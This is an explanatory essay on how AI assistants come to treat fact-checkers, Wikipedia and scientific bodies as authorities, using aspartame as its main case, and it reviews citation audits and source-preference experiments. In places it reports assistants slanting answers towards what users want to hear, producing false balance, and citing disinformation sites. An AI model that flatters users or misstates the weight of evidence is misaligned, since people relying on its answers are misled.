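# Fact-checkers, Wikipedia and scientific bodies as authorities for AI assistants

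## How an assistant comes to treat a claim as settled

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on a language model and serve the general public. People ask them questions of fact, such as "Does aspartame cause cancer?" An assistant has not done the research itself, so its answer depends on what other people have written, and on a disputed question much of that writing repeats the verdicts of a few institutions. These include Wikipedia, fact-checkers such as Snopes, PolitiFact and Full Fact, which publish verdicts on public claims, and scientific bodies, which are the academies, professional societies, expert panels and public agencies that issue findings on scientific questions. Such an institution is an authority when people take its verdict as a reason to believe a claim. Deference means believing or asserting the claim because the authority holds it, without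 judging the evidence oneself.

Suppose the assistant says there is no convincing evidence that aspartame causes cancer at normal intakes, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency lists it as "possibly carcinogenic". An authority could have shaped that answer at four points.

### Where an authority can enter

The earliest influence is the training text. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that actually follows. If thousands of pages continue a sentence about aspartame and cancer with some version of "no convincing evidence", that continuation becomes likely. A regulator's verdict appears in the text many times: on the regulator's website, in news stories, in the encyclopedia article and in student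 essays that paraphrase that article. This repetition makes the model more likely to repeat the verdict but adds no evidence for it, and the trained model has no reliable record of which copy came from which.

Developers also choose how much weight each source gets in training. OpenAI published these weights for GPT-3, its 2020 model. Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion word-pieces in the collection, well under 1%, but OpenAI raised its share of the training mix to 3%. As a result, the model went through Wikipedia more than three times but trained on less than half of the filtered web crawl. In weighting the sources this way, OpenAI chose to trust Wikipedia more than the average web page. Most leading developers have since stopped publishing such figures.

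In later training, people or automatic graders reward some answers over others. In a common version, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A separate model learns from many such choices to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then adjusts the assistant towards answers with high scores. Suppose graders prefer the answer that matches the position of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 80% of comparisons. The matching score gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, whether the graders studied the toxicology or looked the matter up on the FDA's website. Looking it up is sensible when they have only a few minutes for each item. The assistant learns to defer as the graders did, but the score doesn't record that they were deferring. When another model grades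 answers against reference answers or written principles, the assistant picks up the habits of whoever wrote those in much the same way.

Many assistants also search the web before they answer. In this step, called retrieval, the model turns the question into search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and software copies passages from some of the top pages into the model's input. An authority gains influence by ranking high. The wording of the query matters, since "aspartame IARC classification" and "aspartame dangers" will tend to bring up different pages. The search company's view of which sites are trustworthy also matters. Google, for example, pays outside raters to judge sample results under public guidelines that set a higher standard for pages about health and money, and its engineers use the ratings to test changes to the ranking. A publisher that blocks AI crawlers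 may not appear in the results at all.

In the last step, the model weighs the fetched pages. It writes its answer from the question, the retrieved passages, the developer's standing instructions and what it learned in training, and these can conflict. Researchers speak of a knowledge conflict when two documents, or a document and the model's training, give incompatible answers. An authority's name can itself affect the answer. The same sentence may change the answer more when it is attributed to the World Health Organization than to an unknown blog. The weighing also determines how strongly the answer is worded. The same five pages could lead to "Aspartame does not cause cancer", "there is no convincing evidence that it does" or "scientists disagree".

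Of these four points, an outsider can directly observe only retrieval, and only part of it. The links under an answer show some of the pages the system fetched, but usually leave out those it didn't use. A link beside a sentence also does not prove that the sentence came from that page, because the model may have learned the answer in training. Counts of what assistants cite cover only this visible part. Researchers can test the weighing indirectly by giving a model their own documents and changing one thing at a time. The training text and the graders' judgements are not public for most commercial assistants, though some open models are exceptions. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and anyone can search it.

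*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), sets out what US federal agencies should request from companies that sell them language models. Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary card on the model, system or data, user guides and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants further assurance may ask how training affected factual accuracy, which built-in instructions govern answers when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and for features that make a model cite its sources. The agency still mostly sees what the vendor chooses to report, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticised OMB for allowing vendors to evaluate their own performance.

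### How each authority reaches a verdict

Fact-checkers use judgement to choose which claims to check. PolitiFact's editors look for statements that someone can verify, that matter, and that would make an ordinary person wonder whether they are true. Snopes has long chosen from claims that readers send in and claims that are spreading. It rated as false a chain e-mail from the late 1990s that blamed aspartame for multiple sclerosis and lupus. Because fact-checkers don't choose claims at random, the share of a politician's checked statements rated false does not measure how often that politician says false things.

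The checker then asks the speaker for evidence, looks for original documents and data, and calls people who know the subject. For a medical claim, the checker usually quotes a health agency or a specialist. Checkers rarely assess the underlying studies from scratch, so their verdict is often a report of what a scientific body has found. In such cases, an assistant that cites both the checker and the scientific body seems to have two authorities but has only one. Two authorities are independent to the degree that they reached the same verdict without relying on each other or on a common source.

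Fact-checking organisations present their verdicts differently. PolitiFact has six ratings, from True down to Pants on Fire; the reporter proposes one, three editors discuss it, and two votes decide. Snopes adds labels for special cases, such as photographs with the wrong caption. Full Fact, in Britain, generally states its conclusion in a sentence or two instead of using a graded scale. Many organisations also attach the verdict to the page in a machine-readable format called ClaimReview, which has fields for the claim, the person who made it and the rating. This makes it easy for software to pick up the rating and separate it from the article's lengthy qualifications, though "Half True" in particular means very little without the article.

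The International Fact-Checking Network, which belongs to the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, runs a code of principles for fact-checkers. Signatories commit to being non-partisan and fair, being open about their sources, funding and methods, and correcting mistakes publicly. An outside assessor examines each applicant, and the network's board decides whether to admit it. The assessor checks whether the organisation's procedure is fair but does not re-investigate its verdicts, so a signatory can follow the whole code and still get a claim wrong. Poynter also owns PolitiFact, one of the signatories.

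Wikipedia cannot rely on its editors' expertise, because they are volunteers and many are anonymous. Its verifiability policy instead requires that readers be able to check an article's content against a published, reliable source. For years the policy described this standard as "verifiability, not truth". Editors who are certain that aspartame is harmless cannot say so in an article without a source, even if they are right. Another rule forbids original research, which includes combining two sources to reach a conclusion that neither states.

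Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy covers what editors should do when reliable sources differ. They should state uncontested facts as plain facts and attribute opinions to whoever holds them. They should also represent the significant published views fairly and give each one space according to its prominence in reliable sources, whatever its popularity among the public or editors. Wikipedia calls this due weight. For example, the article on the Earth does not present a flat Earth as a rival theory. For aspartame, the rule means that one alarming rat study gets less room than the reviews that weighed it against other studies.

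Two further guidelines link Wikipedia to the scientific bodies. Editors may write that scientists agree on something only if a source directly says so; they may not count papers and declare a majority themselves. On medical topics, they should prefer systematic reviews and the guidelines of major health organisations to single studies. Editors settle disputes by discussion, and an uninvolved editor may close a long one in favour of the side that argued better from policy, even if the other side had more votes. They also keep a list of rated sources, which is itself disputed. A Wikipedia article is therefore a summary of what acceptable sources have published, including any delay or slant in those sources.

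Of the three, only scientific bodies routinely judge the studies themselves. One way is an evidence review, which starts from a fixed question and a documented search, sets rules for which studies count, and grades the evidence. Under GRADE, a widely used grading system, the certainty of a body of evidence is high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually at low. Reviewers lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, indirectness or signs that unwelcome findings went unpublished, and may raise it for a very large effect. A "low certainty" rating means that further research could easily change the estimate, but people often misread it as meaning that the claim is probably false.

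An expert panel's conclusion depends heavily on the question it was asked, as the case of aspartame shows. In June 2023, outside scientists convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, judged the evidence from people, laboratory animals and biological mechanisms to be "limited" and placed aspartame in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". For evidence in people, IARC uses "limited" to mean that a positive association is credible but chance, bias or confounding could reasonably explain it. The groups rank how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer at some dose, not how much cancer it causes, so processed meat and plutonium are both in Group 1.

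A separate committee on food additives, which the World Health Organization runs with the UN's food agency, assessed how much aspartame a person can safely consume. It kept the existing daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 2,800 milligrams, or between 9 and 14 cans of diet soda at 200 to 300 milligrams a can. The committee and IARC released their findings together in July 2023, and the two do not contradict each other. An assistant that retrieved only IARC's finding and wrote that the World Health Organization considers aspartame a possible cause of cancer would be reporting a real finding, but it would not be answering the question most users had asked.

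Scientific panels reach their conclusions by voting or negotiation. The FDA's advisory committees vote in public, and the agency usually follows the vote but does not have to. IARC's working groups aim for broad agreement, and the chair may poll members when agreement is unclear. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists write the reports, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists present. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" to mean at least 90%. An assistant that paraphrases "likely" as "scientists have established" overstates the panel's confidence.

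Position statements follow looser standards. A professional society's board or committee adopts a statement on behalf of the members, sometimes after a full evidence review and sometimes on the judgement of a small working group. The statement may mix findings with recommendations or with the interests of the profession. Position statements also go out of date. The American Academy of Pediatrics' policy statements expire after five years unless it reaffirms them, but expired statements stay on the web and in the training text.

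### True, agreed and declared

The sentence "it is established that aspartame is safe" can mean three things. It can mean that aspartame does not harm people at the doses they consume, which is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. It can mean that nearly all the toxicologists and epidemiologists who have studied aspartame think it is harmless at those doses. Or it can mean that an agency with the authority to do so has issued a finding of safety, on a particular date and in particular words.

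Official medical positions can be wrong for years, as they were about stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, working in Perth, Australia, found a bacterium in the stomachs of ulcer patients and argued that it caused the disease, when most specialists blamed acid and stress. They were right. Expert opinion moved over the following decade, and in 1994 a consensus panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. An assistant that deferred to official positions in 1985 would have been wrong about ulcers, but it would have been wrong far more often if it had sided with every pair of dissenting doctors. It could not have told from the official positions which pair to believe.

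In a few cases, an official body's declaration does settle the matter. When the International Astronomical Union voted in 2006 on a definition of "planet", Pluto stopped being one under the official nomenclature, because the vote was about how to use a word. Likewise, a government decides which vaccines are on its recommended list, but whether the recommendations are wise depends on evidence. Assistants can go from reporting a recommendation to treating it as wise within a sentence, and the phrase "according to the agency" often makes the shift hard to notice.

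Expert agreement also has to be measured before anyone can report it. An official body's finding may be the best available evidence of what experts think, but it records the views of the people on the panel at the time. A survey of specialists or a count of published conclusions can give a different result, and the survey's result depends on who counts as a specialist.

False balance is presenting a claim as open between two sides when the evidence strongly favours one. An article can mislead in this way even if every sentence in it is accurate, because of how much attention it gives each side. The term comes from criticism of journalism. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, in *Balance as Bias* (2004), examined a sample of articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and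 the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it, long after climate scientists had largely settled on the first.

An assistant can produce false balance in several ways. A search may return one page from each side, and the answer gives each a paragraph. Or graders may have rewarded an even-handed tone on political questions so consistently that the assistant also uses it on chemistry questions. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and treat a contested claim as settled because the highest-ranking pages agree. A critic can't identify either mistake from the text of the answer alone. The critic must already have a view of where the evidence lies, and will often have got that view from one of the authorities whose standing is in dispute.

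### What developers and the US government ask for in writing

*Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, directly addresses how Claude should treat official bodies. Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It should also "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". Claude can still often defer to these bodies, since an agency's finding is evidence, and on most medical questions it is better evidence than a model's reading of a few abstracts. Anthropic asks for balanced perspectives only "where relevant". It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because a system that talks with so many people could shift opinion across a whole society. The passage doesn't rank official bodies or set a threshold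 for departing from their positions. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the text.

OpenAI rewrote its counterpart, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), objectivity remains one of the firmer defaults: a user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the person would like to hear. Zvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reproduces an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court ruling. The good answer reports what supporters and critics say of the ruling, and the bad one slants the news without saying so. This guards against flattery, but it does not settle whom to believe on aspartame. The superseded version (OpenAI, 2025) gave more guidance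 on that question. It directed the model to stress the positions with the strongest scientific support and to divide attention by both acceptance and evidence, two measures that would have given different answers about ulcers in 1985. OpenAI acknowledged in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), some months before the rewrite, that its production models did not yet fully follow the document.

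The US government sets terms for the models it buys. A memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued under an executive order of July 2025, requires models that agencies procure to be "truth-seeking". They must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued a softer contract clause on 28 September 2026. It took effect on 19 October and covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause, as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, requires contractors to make "reasonable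 efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and allows the government to test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. "Reliable information" is also open to interpretation because OMB's memo does not define it, so an official who tests a model on aspartame must first decide whose answer to mark as correct.

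## What deployed assistants cite

Since 2025, academic researchers and marketing companies have counted how often assistants link to different sites in their answers. They usually report citation share, which some studies define as the percentage of an assistant's citations that point to a given site and others as the percentage of its answers that cite the site. Studies also differ in whose questions they use, which explains a good part of the disagreement between their results.

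### News outlets

The best evidence on news sources comes from questions that real people asked. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from AI Search Arena, where users put a question to two models and can pick the better answer. The conversations, held between March and May 2025, involved 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations to 83,533 sites. Only 1,795 of the sites were news outlets, and they received 9% of the citations.

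That 9% combines figures that differ widely between companies. By Yang's counts, Perplexity's models attached about nine links to an average answer and OpenAI's fewer than two, so Perplexity supplied 70% of all the citations. News made up a larger share of OpenAI's citations (19%, compared with 8% for Perplexity), but an average Perplexity answer had more news links (0.7, compared with 0.3 for OpenAI).

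A few outlets took a large part of the news citations. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's and the Associated Press 12.2%. The top 20 outlets together received 67.3% of OpenAI's, 31.9% of Google's and 28.5% of Perplexity's. Yang summarised the concentration with the Gini index:

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of citations to outlet i, U is the number of outlets, x̄ is the mean number of citations per outlet, and the sum runs over all pairs in both orders. The index is 0 when every outlet gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one outlet gets nearly all of them. Four outlets with 7, 1, 1 and 1 citations would score 0.45. OpenAI's models scored 0.83, Perplexity's 0.77 and Google's 0.69. Perplexity's top 20 outlets took a smaller share of citations than Google's, but its score is higher because it also cited hundreds of outlets only once or twice.

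Yang scored outlets' political leaning using data on more than 1.5 million Twitter users whom researchers had matched to US voter registration records. Scores range from −1 if mostly Democrats share an outlet's links to +1 if mostly Republicans do. Yang called outlets below −0.33 left-leaning and those above 0.33 right-leaning. Left-leaning outlets received 26.3% of Google's news citations, 23.6% of Perplexity's and 14.5% of OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets received 0.8%, 1.2% and 0.3%. Nearly all the other news citations went to centrist outlets.

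Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. The gap between the two ends is large, but the score is based on who shares an outlet's links on American Twitter, not on what its articles say. The Russian business site RBC, the Chinese portal Sina and BioMed Central, which publishes medical journals, all count as left-leaning news. With other factors held constant, the left-leaning share was about 10 percentage points higher in answers to users in Mexico or Russia than in answers to users in the US, so foreign outlets probably account for some of the lean. The cut-offs may also hide some of it. *The New York Times*, CNN and *The Guardian* all fall in the centre, and a critic who places them on the left would say the figures understate the problem. There is also no agreed baseline, because nobody has measured what share of the relevant reporting right-leaning outlets produce.

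Yang also used a regression on 9,098 answers to English-language questions to test whether the differences between companies came from the models or from what users asked. The differences remained after controls for the user's country and the question's topic and purpose, so Yang concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the systems. I think the test would be firmer with more political questions, because the ten topics included stock prices and battles between fictional characters but not politics. The regression also explained only 12% of the variation in the left-leaning share. Earlier audits found a similar lean in Google's search results, so the assistants' lean may come from the search engines they use.

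Few citations went to news outlets rated low-quality. Yang took quality scores from a list that combines several sets of ratings, some by professional fact-checkers. Among citations to rated outlets, 96.2% of OpenAI's, 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's went to high-quality ones. About a fifth of news citations went to outlets without a rating. Google's most-cited news site, indiatimes.com, was one of the few popular sites in the low-quality group.

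Yang analyzed 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. He estimated how each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning, using the same kind of formula that developers use to learn from graders' choices. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets had a statistically significant effect, while longer answers won more often. The result is weak evidence about right-leaning sources, because so few answers cited any. It also doesn't show that users checked the sources and found them acceptable. Yang points to an experiment by Li and Aral in which adding citations raised people's trust whether or not the links were valid or relevant. If most users choose this way, training an assistant on their choices would do little to improve its sources.

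### Claims that fact-checkers have already judged

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) took 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles and reworded them. The claims covered health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues, and included the claim that mRNA vaccines alter human DNA. They then put each claim to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen Chat in six wordings, with web search on. Three wordings represented a user who wants to check the claim ("Is it true that…") and three a user who believes it ("From what I have seen, it is likely that…").

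Whether the user believed the claim made little difference to the credibility of the sources cited. When the user believed it, low-credibility sites rose from 1.81% to 2.73% of GPT-4o's rated sources and from 1.87% to 2.20% of GPT-5's. Qwen Chat's share barely moved, and Perplexity's fell slightly. The margins of error overlap in every case. However, one of the three "checking" prompts also took the claim for granted, since it began "Given that" and asked the assistant to explain the claim with evidence. This may have narrowed the difference. The comparison also covers only sources, not whether an assistant was more likely to agree with a user who believed the claim.

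Fact-checking sites supplied 35.3% of Perplexity's citations, 27.0% of GPT-4o's, 23.6% of GPT-5's and 15.8% of Qwen Chat's. About nine in ten chats with the two OpenAI models cited at least one such site. These shares are high partly because the researchers chose claims that already had at least one fact-check online. The assistants rarely found the exact article that a claim came from, but other fact-checkers had often covered the same rumour.

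Low-credibility sites made up only 2% of GPT-5's rated sources, yet 15% of its chats cited a disinformation site. GPT-5 gave about 20 links per chat, so each chat had many chances to include a bad one. Perplexity gave about six, and 3.5% of its chats cited a disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. When GPT-5 switched itself into a slower reasoning mode, 85.8% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 69.8% otherwise. But it switched in only 58 of 600 chats, and good sources may have been easier to find for those questions.

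Fact-checkers are much less prominent on a more ordinary mix of questions. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. All were questions people had typed into AI tools, 432 of them on the platform that Yang studied. No fact-checking organisation was among the 25 most-cited sites, so none received more than the 0.4% of citations that went to the 25th. Fact-checkers could still have a larger share between them, but assistants seem to cite them mainly when a question repeats a rumour they have covered.

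Some of the apparent fact-checks that assistants cite may be written by AI. The assistants cited 28 pages from factually.co, which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool, and a detector classed all 28 as AI-generated. Of all the cited pages whose text the researchers could retrieve, the detector classed about 16% as AI-generated. That is probably an underestimate, because in a trial the detector missed nearly a third of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

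### Agencies, journals and encyclopedias

Health audits give the clearest counts by type of authority. For *Sources of Truth* (2026), Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview 20 English questions about mental health, such as "How is PTSD diagnosed?", in June and July 2026. They asked each question five times as written and five times with a request to list sources. They also put the questions to a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, through its developer interface. The table gives the percentage of citations that went to each type of authority.

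| Type of source | ChatGPT | Google AI Overview | Perplexity | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and public health | 26.4 | 14.2 | 20.9 | 70.6 |
| Journals and universities | 22.3 | 18.0 | 24.3 | 11.6 |
| Commercial health sites | 22.7 | 25.7 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Non-profit hospitals | 9.1 | 15.4 | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| Other non-profits and advocacy | 10.0 | 17.4 | 19.0 | 5.2 |
| Encyclopedias | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
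| News | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Social media and video | 1.5 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

For the three products combined, the government share was 22.6% and the encyclopedia share was 3.9%. ChatGPT dominates these totals, with nearly 60% of the English citations. This is because a few of its answers about medication and treatment guidelines had very many links, though its median answer had about as many as the others'. Weighting the three products equally would cut the encyclopedia share to a little over 2%.

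The mix of sources also varied with the kind of question. Journals and universities supplied 56.9% of citations on whether a treatment works. Commercial health sites had their largest share, 33.7%, on medication questions, with many links to drugs.com and GoodRx. Asking for sources changed the mix by about two percentage points at most.

The last column shows that a model can be a poor stand-in for the product. GPT-5.4 mini cited 21 sites in English, while ChatGPT cited 641. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model serves free users who are not logged in, so the gap could come from the model, the software around it or both. Perplexity's product and its developer version cited nearly the same mix of sources.

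Answers to Spanish questions most often cited Spanish pages on US federal sites such as MedlinePlus. Only 11.3% of the citations were to the national web domains of Spanish-speaking countries. Everyone entering the questions was in the United States, which may have skewed the results. ChatGPT gave no sources for a third of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana.

None of these categories matches the scientific bodies that issue findings. Nguyen and colleagues place the World Health Organization under government and the American Psychiatric Association under advocacy. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) lists 41 medical societies, charities and similar organisations among ChatGPT's health sources, with 53 citations between them. The American Psychiatric Association has the most, with four.

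A larger problem is how to classify PubMed Central, a US government archive of journal articles by researchers around the world. Nguyen and colleagues count it as academic, while Allaham and Diakopoulos count it as government. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, government sites received 33% of the citations to the top 25 sites. Counting PubMed Central and its sister index PubMed with the journals would cut that to about 18%. The remaining government sites include NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency, but also the White House, which is a party to many of the disputes people ask about.

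### Why counts of Wikipedia disagree

Most published counts of Wikipedia's share of citations come from companies that help businesses appear in AI answers. Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* covers American prompts in early 2026. Goodie counted 58.6 million citations across four assistants, and Limy's *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?* covers 7.6 billion across five products. The newest figure comes from Ong (2026), *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, published by the marketing-software company Ahrefs.

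| Count | Period | Assistants | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT | 13.15% |
| Similarweb | January–February 2026 | Google AI Mode | 5.21% |
| Goodie | October 2025–March 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity | 3.4% |
| Limy | May 2025–August 2026 | Five products together | 0.39% |
| Limy | First month, then last | OpenAI only | 5.32%, then 0.29% |
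| Ong | November 2026 | ChatGPT | 10.1% of citations to the top 50 sites |

A site's reported share can differ several-fold depending on the denominator. Suppose an assistant gives ten answers. Five are short replies to factual questions, each with one link to Wikipedia and one to another site. The other five are shopping guides, each with 18 links and none to Wikipedia. Wikipedia has 5 of the 100 citations, or 5%, but appears in 50% of the answers. If Wikipedia is among the three most-cited sites and those three received 25 links in total, it has 20% of the citations to the top three.

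In real data, too, Wikipedia's share depends on which citations make up the total. Allaham and Diakopoulos counted 1,189 citations to English Wikipedia, which were 15.2% of citations to the top 25 sites and 3.6% of all citations. Ong's 10.1% is a share of citations to the top 50 sites. If those sites received a third of all ChatGPT's citations, Wikipedia's share of the total would be about 3.4%. Goodie defines citation share as a percentage of answers but describes its data as a count of citations, so its 3.4% could be a share of either.

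Companies also differ on what counts as a citation. Similarweb's top 20 for ChatGPT includes image servers for Amazon and Squarespace websites, so some of the citations it counts are probably images. Similarweb says it analysed nearly 600,000 citations across both products, but its counts and percentages work out to about 900,000 for ChatGPT alone. It groups all of Wikipedia's language editions under one address, while Goodie lists the English edition.

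Dates and the mix of products explain part of Limy's low figure. Google AI Mode, which cited Wikipedia least (0.14%), supplied over 40% of Limy's citations. But in January 2026, when Similarweb was also counting, Wikipedia's share across Limy's five products was 1.11%. OpenAI supplied about 22% of Limy's citations over the whole period. If that also held in January, and every Wikipedia citation came from OpenAI, Wikipedia would still have made up only about 5% of OpenAI's citations, well short of 13%.

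The remaining factor is the prompts. Limy's sample covers 977 accounts, and 58% of the citations came from answers to commercial prompts. Wikipedia's share was only slightly lower for commercial prompts (0.36%) than for general ones (0.45%), but a "general" prompt in an airline's account is presumably still about travel. Subject matter can have a large effect, as in Goodie's data, where Wikipedia's share was 10.4% for hotels and 2.2% for retail banking. Wikipedia can also be the most cited source with a low share. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, found that it led in 11 of 12 query languages even though all the questions were about brands. In a separate count for Polish brands, four recruitment sites together received more than twice as many citations as Polish Wikipedia. Grokipedia, an AI-written rival from Elon Musk's company xAI, is also cited, but far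 less often than Wikipedia.

Product changes make citation trends harder to interpret. In May 2026, ChatGPT replaced its footnote-style citations with clickable brand names inside the answer, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Such a change can alter citation counts even if the assistant reads the same pages as before. But it cannot explain most of the decline Limy reports, which happened before May. Limy stresses a sudden drop from 0.52% to 0.27% between March and April, but its own monthly figures show that the share had already halved between January and March.

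Ong still ranked Wikipedia first in November. Ong's 10.1% and Limy's final 0.29% could describe the same answers only if the top 50 sites received just 3% or so of ChatGPT's citations. So the two companies are almost certainly counting answers to different questions, and neither figure shows that ChatGPT has stopped using Wikipedia for everyone.

The companies' commercial interest affects what they emphasise. Goodie tells potential customers that marketing can directly affect about 74% of the most-cited sites. It gives Wikipedia the highest "influence score" on its list, 92 out of 100, but later says there is "no real marketing path in". The counts may still be accurate, but outsiders can't rerun them without the prompts. For health, politics and the environment, the academic audits are a better guide. Both put the encyclopedia share at about 4%, although the mental-health figure comes almost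 entirely from ChatGPT.

### What a link leaves out

Citation counts miss the influence an authority has on an answer through training. In the audit by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only about half of the requests. It searched 88.4% of the time when asked for sources and 12.1% of the time otherwise. When it didn't search, it still wrote a full answer, averaging over 1,300 characters, but cited nothing. Those answers could draw on whatever the model had learned from health agencies or Wikipedia during training, but a citation count would leave those sources out.

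ChatGPT gave no citations in 14.5% of answers in the same audit. Assistants sometimes omit citations even when explicitly told to include them. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash gave at least one link in 98.3% of responses after such an instruction, Grok 4 in 88.1% and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%.

Readers also can't tell from the links which page, if any, caused the answer. A page that changed the answer may not be listed, since Perplexity, for instance, often retrieves more pages than it cites.

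Researchers can more easily check whether the cited page supports the answer. Vykopal and colleagues split each response into single factual statements, retrieved the most relevant passages from the pages it cited, and had another language model judge whether the passages supported each statement. They found support for 86.0% of Perplexity's statements, 84.5% of GPT-5's, 82.8% of GPT-4o's and 74.1% of Qwen Chat's. The test was lenient with statements that had no citation of their own, because any page cited in the response could count as support. The judging model can also make mistakes, and it was given only five short passages at a time.

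Some links have nothing to do with the question. Nguyen and colleagues found that an assistant answering a question about anxiety medication cited Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise, next to a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. A tally of encyclopedia citations would count that link like any other. Even when a cited page supports an answer, this shows only that the two agree, so an assistant that accurately copies a false page would pass a test of citation support. In responses where Qwen Chat cited at least one unreliable source, such sources supported about 60% of the statements.

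## Experiments on which source a model believes

Researchers test whether an authority's name affects a model's answer by giving the model the same text and changing only the source attached to it. If the answer shifts consistently, the name is responsible. Citation counts can't isolate this effect, because the authority's page may also rank high or answer the question directly.

### Invented facts from invented sources

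For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) took 373 invented people, buildings, companies and other entities from an existing dataset, each with a table of attributes, and made copies of the tables with one value changed. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. Because the entities are fictional, there was no right answer for the models to have learned in training. Without source names, the models picked the altered value about half the time.

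The researchers also made up the sources, which included government agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers that combined typical American titles with fictional towns, social media handles, and people with ordinary names. Invented names prevent the politics and history of real outlets from affecting the results.

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each prompt showed two conflicting tables and a question such as "What is the date of birth of Sarah Kim?", which the model had to answer with A or B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter. They showed every pair of tables in both orders because many models favour a table because of its position.

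The measure of source preference is a subtraction:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

In a made-up example, a model that sees no source names gives A a probability of 0.54 and B 0.36, with the rest on other words. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives A 0.60. With a civil registry's name on table A and a social media handle on table B, A rises to 0.72. The source preference is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points towards the registry. With the tables in the opposite order, the registry's answer might rise from 0.44 to 0.60, a shift of 16 points, and the average would be 14. The 72% alone would be misleading because the model already leaned towards table A without any names.

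All 13 models gave more support to a table with a named source than to one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, the overall ranking put government first, newspapers second, and social media accounts and private individuals last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both social media accounts and private individuals. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.74 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction or replaced the answer letters with numbers. Models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

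The size of the preference for government sources depends on what they are compared with. In Gemma-3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, an agency's name shifted the answer by 29.6 points when the competing table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the competing source was a social media account. For that model, having a source mattered much more than which source it was.

The ranking is also not very surprising. Civil registries record dates of birth, so a careful person would side with them too. We can infer little from this about whether a model would side with a government on a disputed scientific question, where the agency may have no special access to the facts. None of the four kinds of source was a scientific body.

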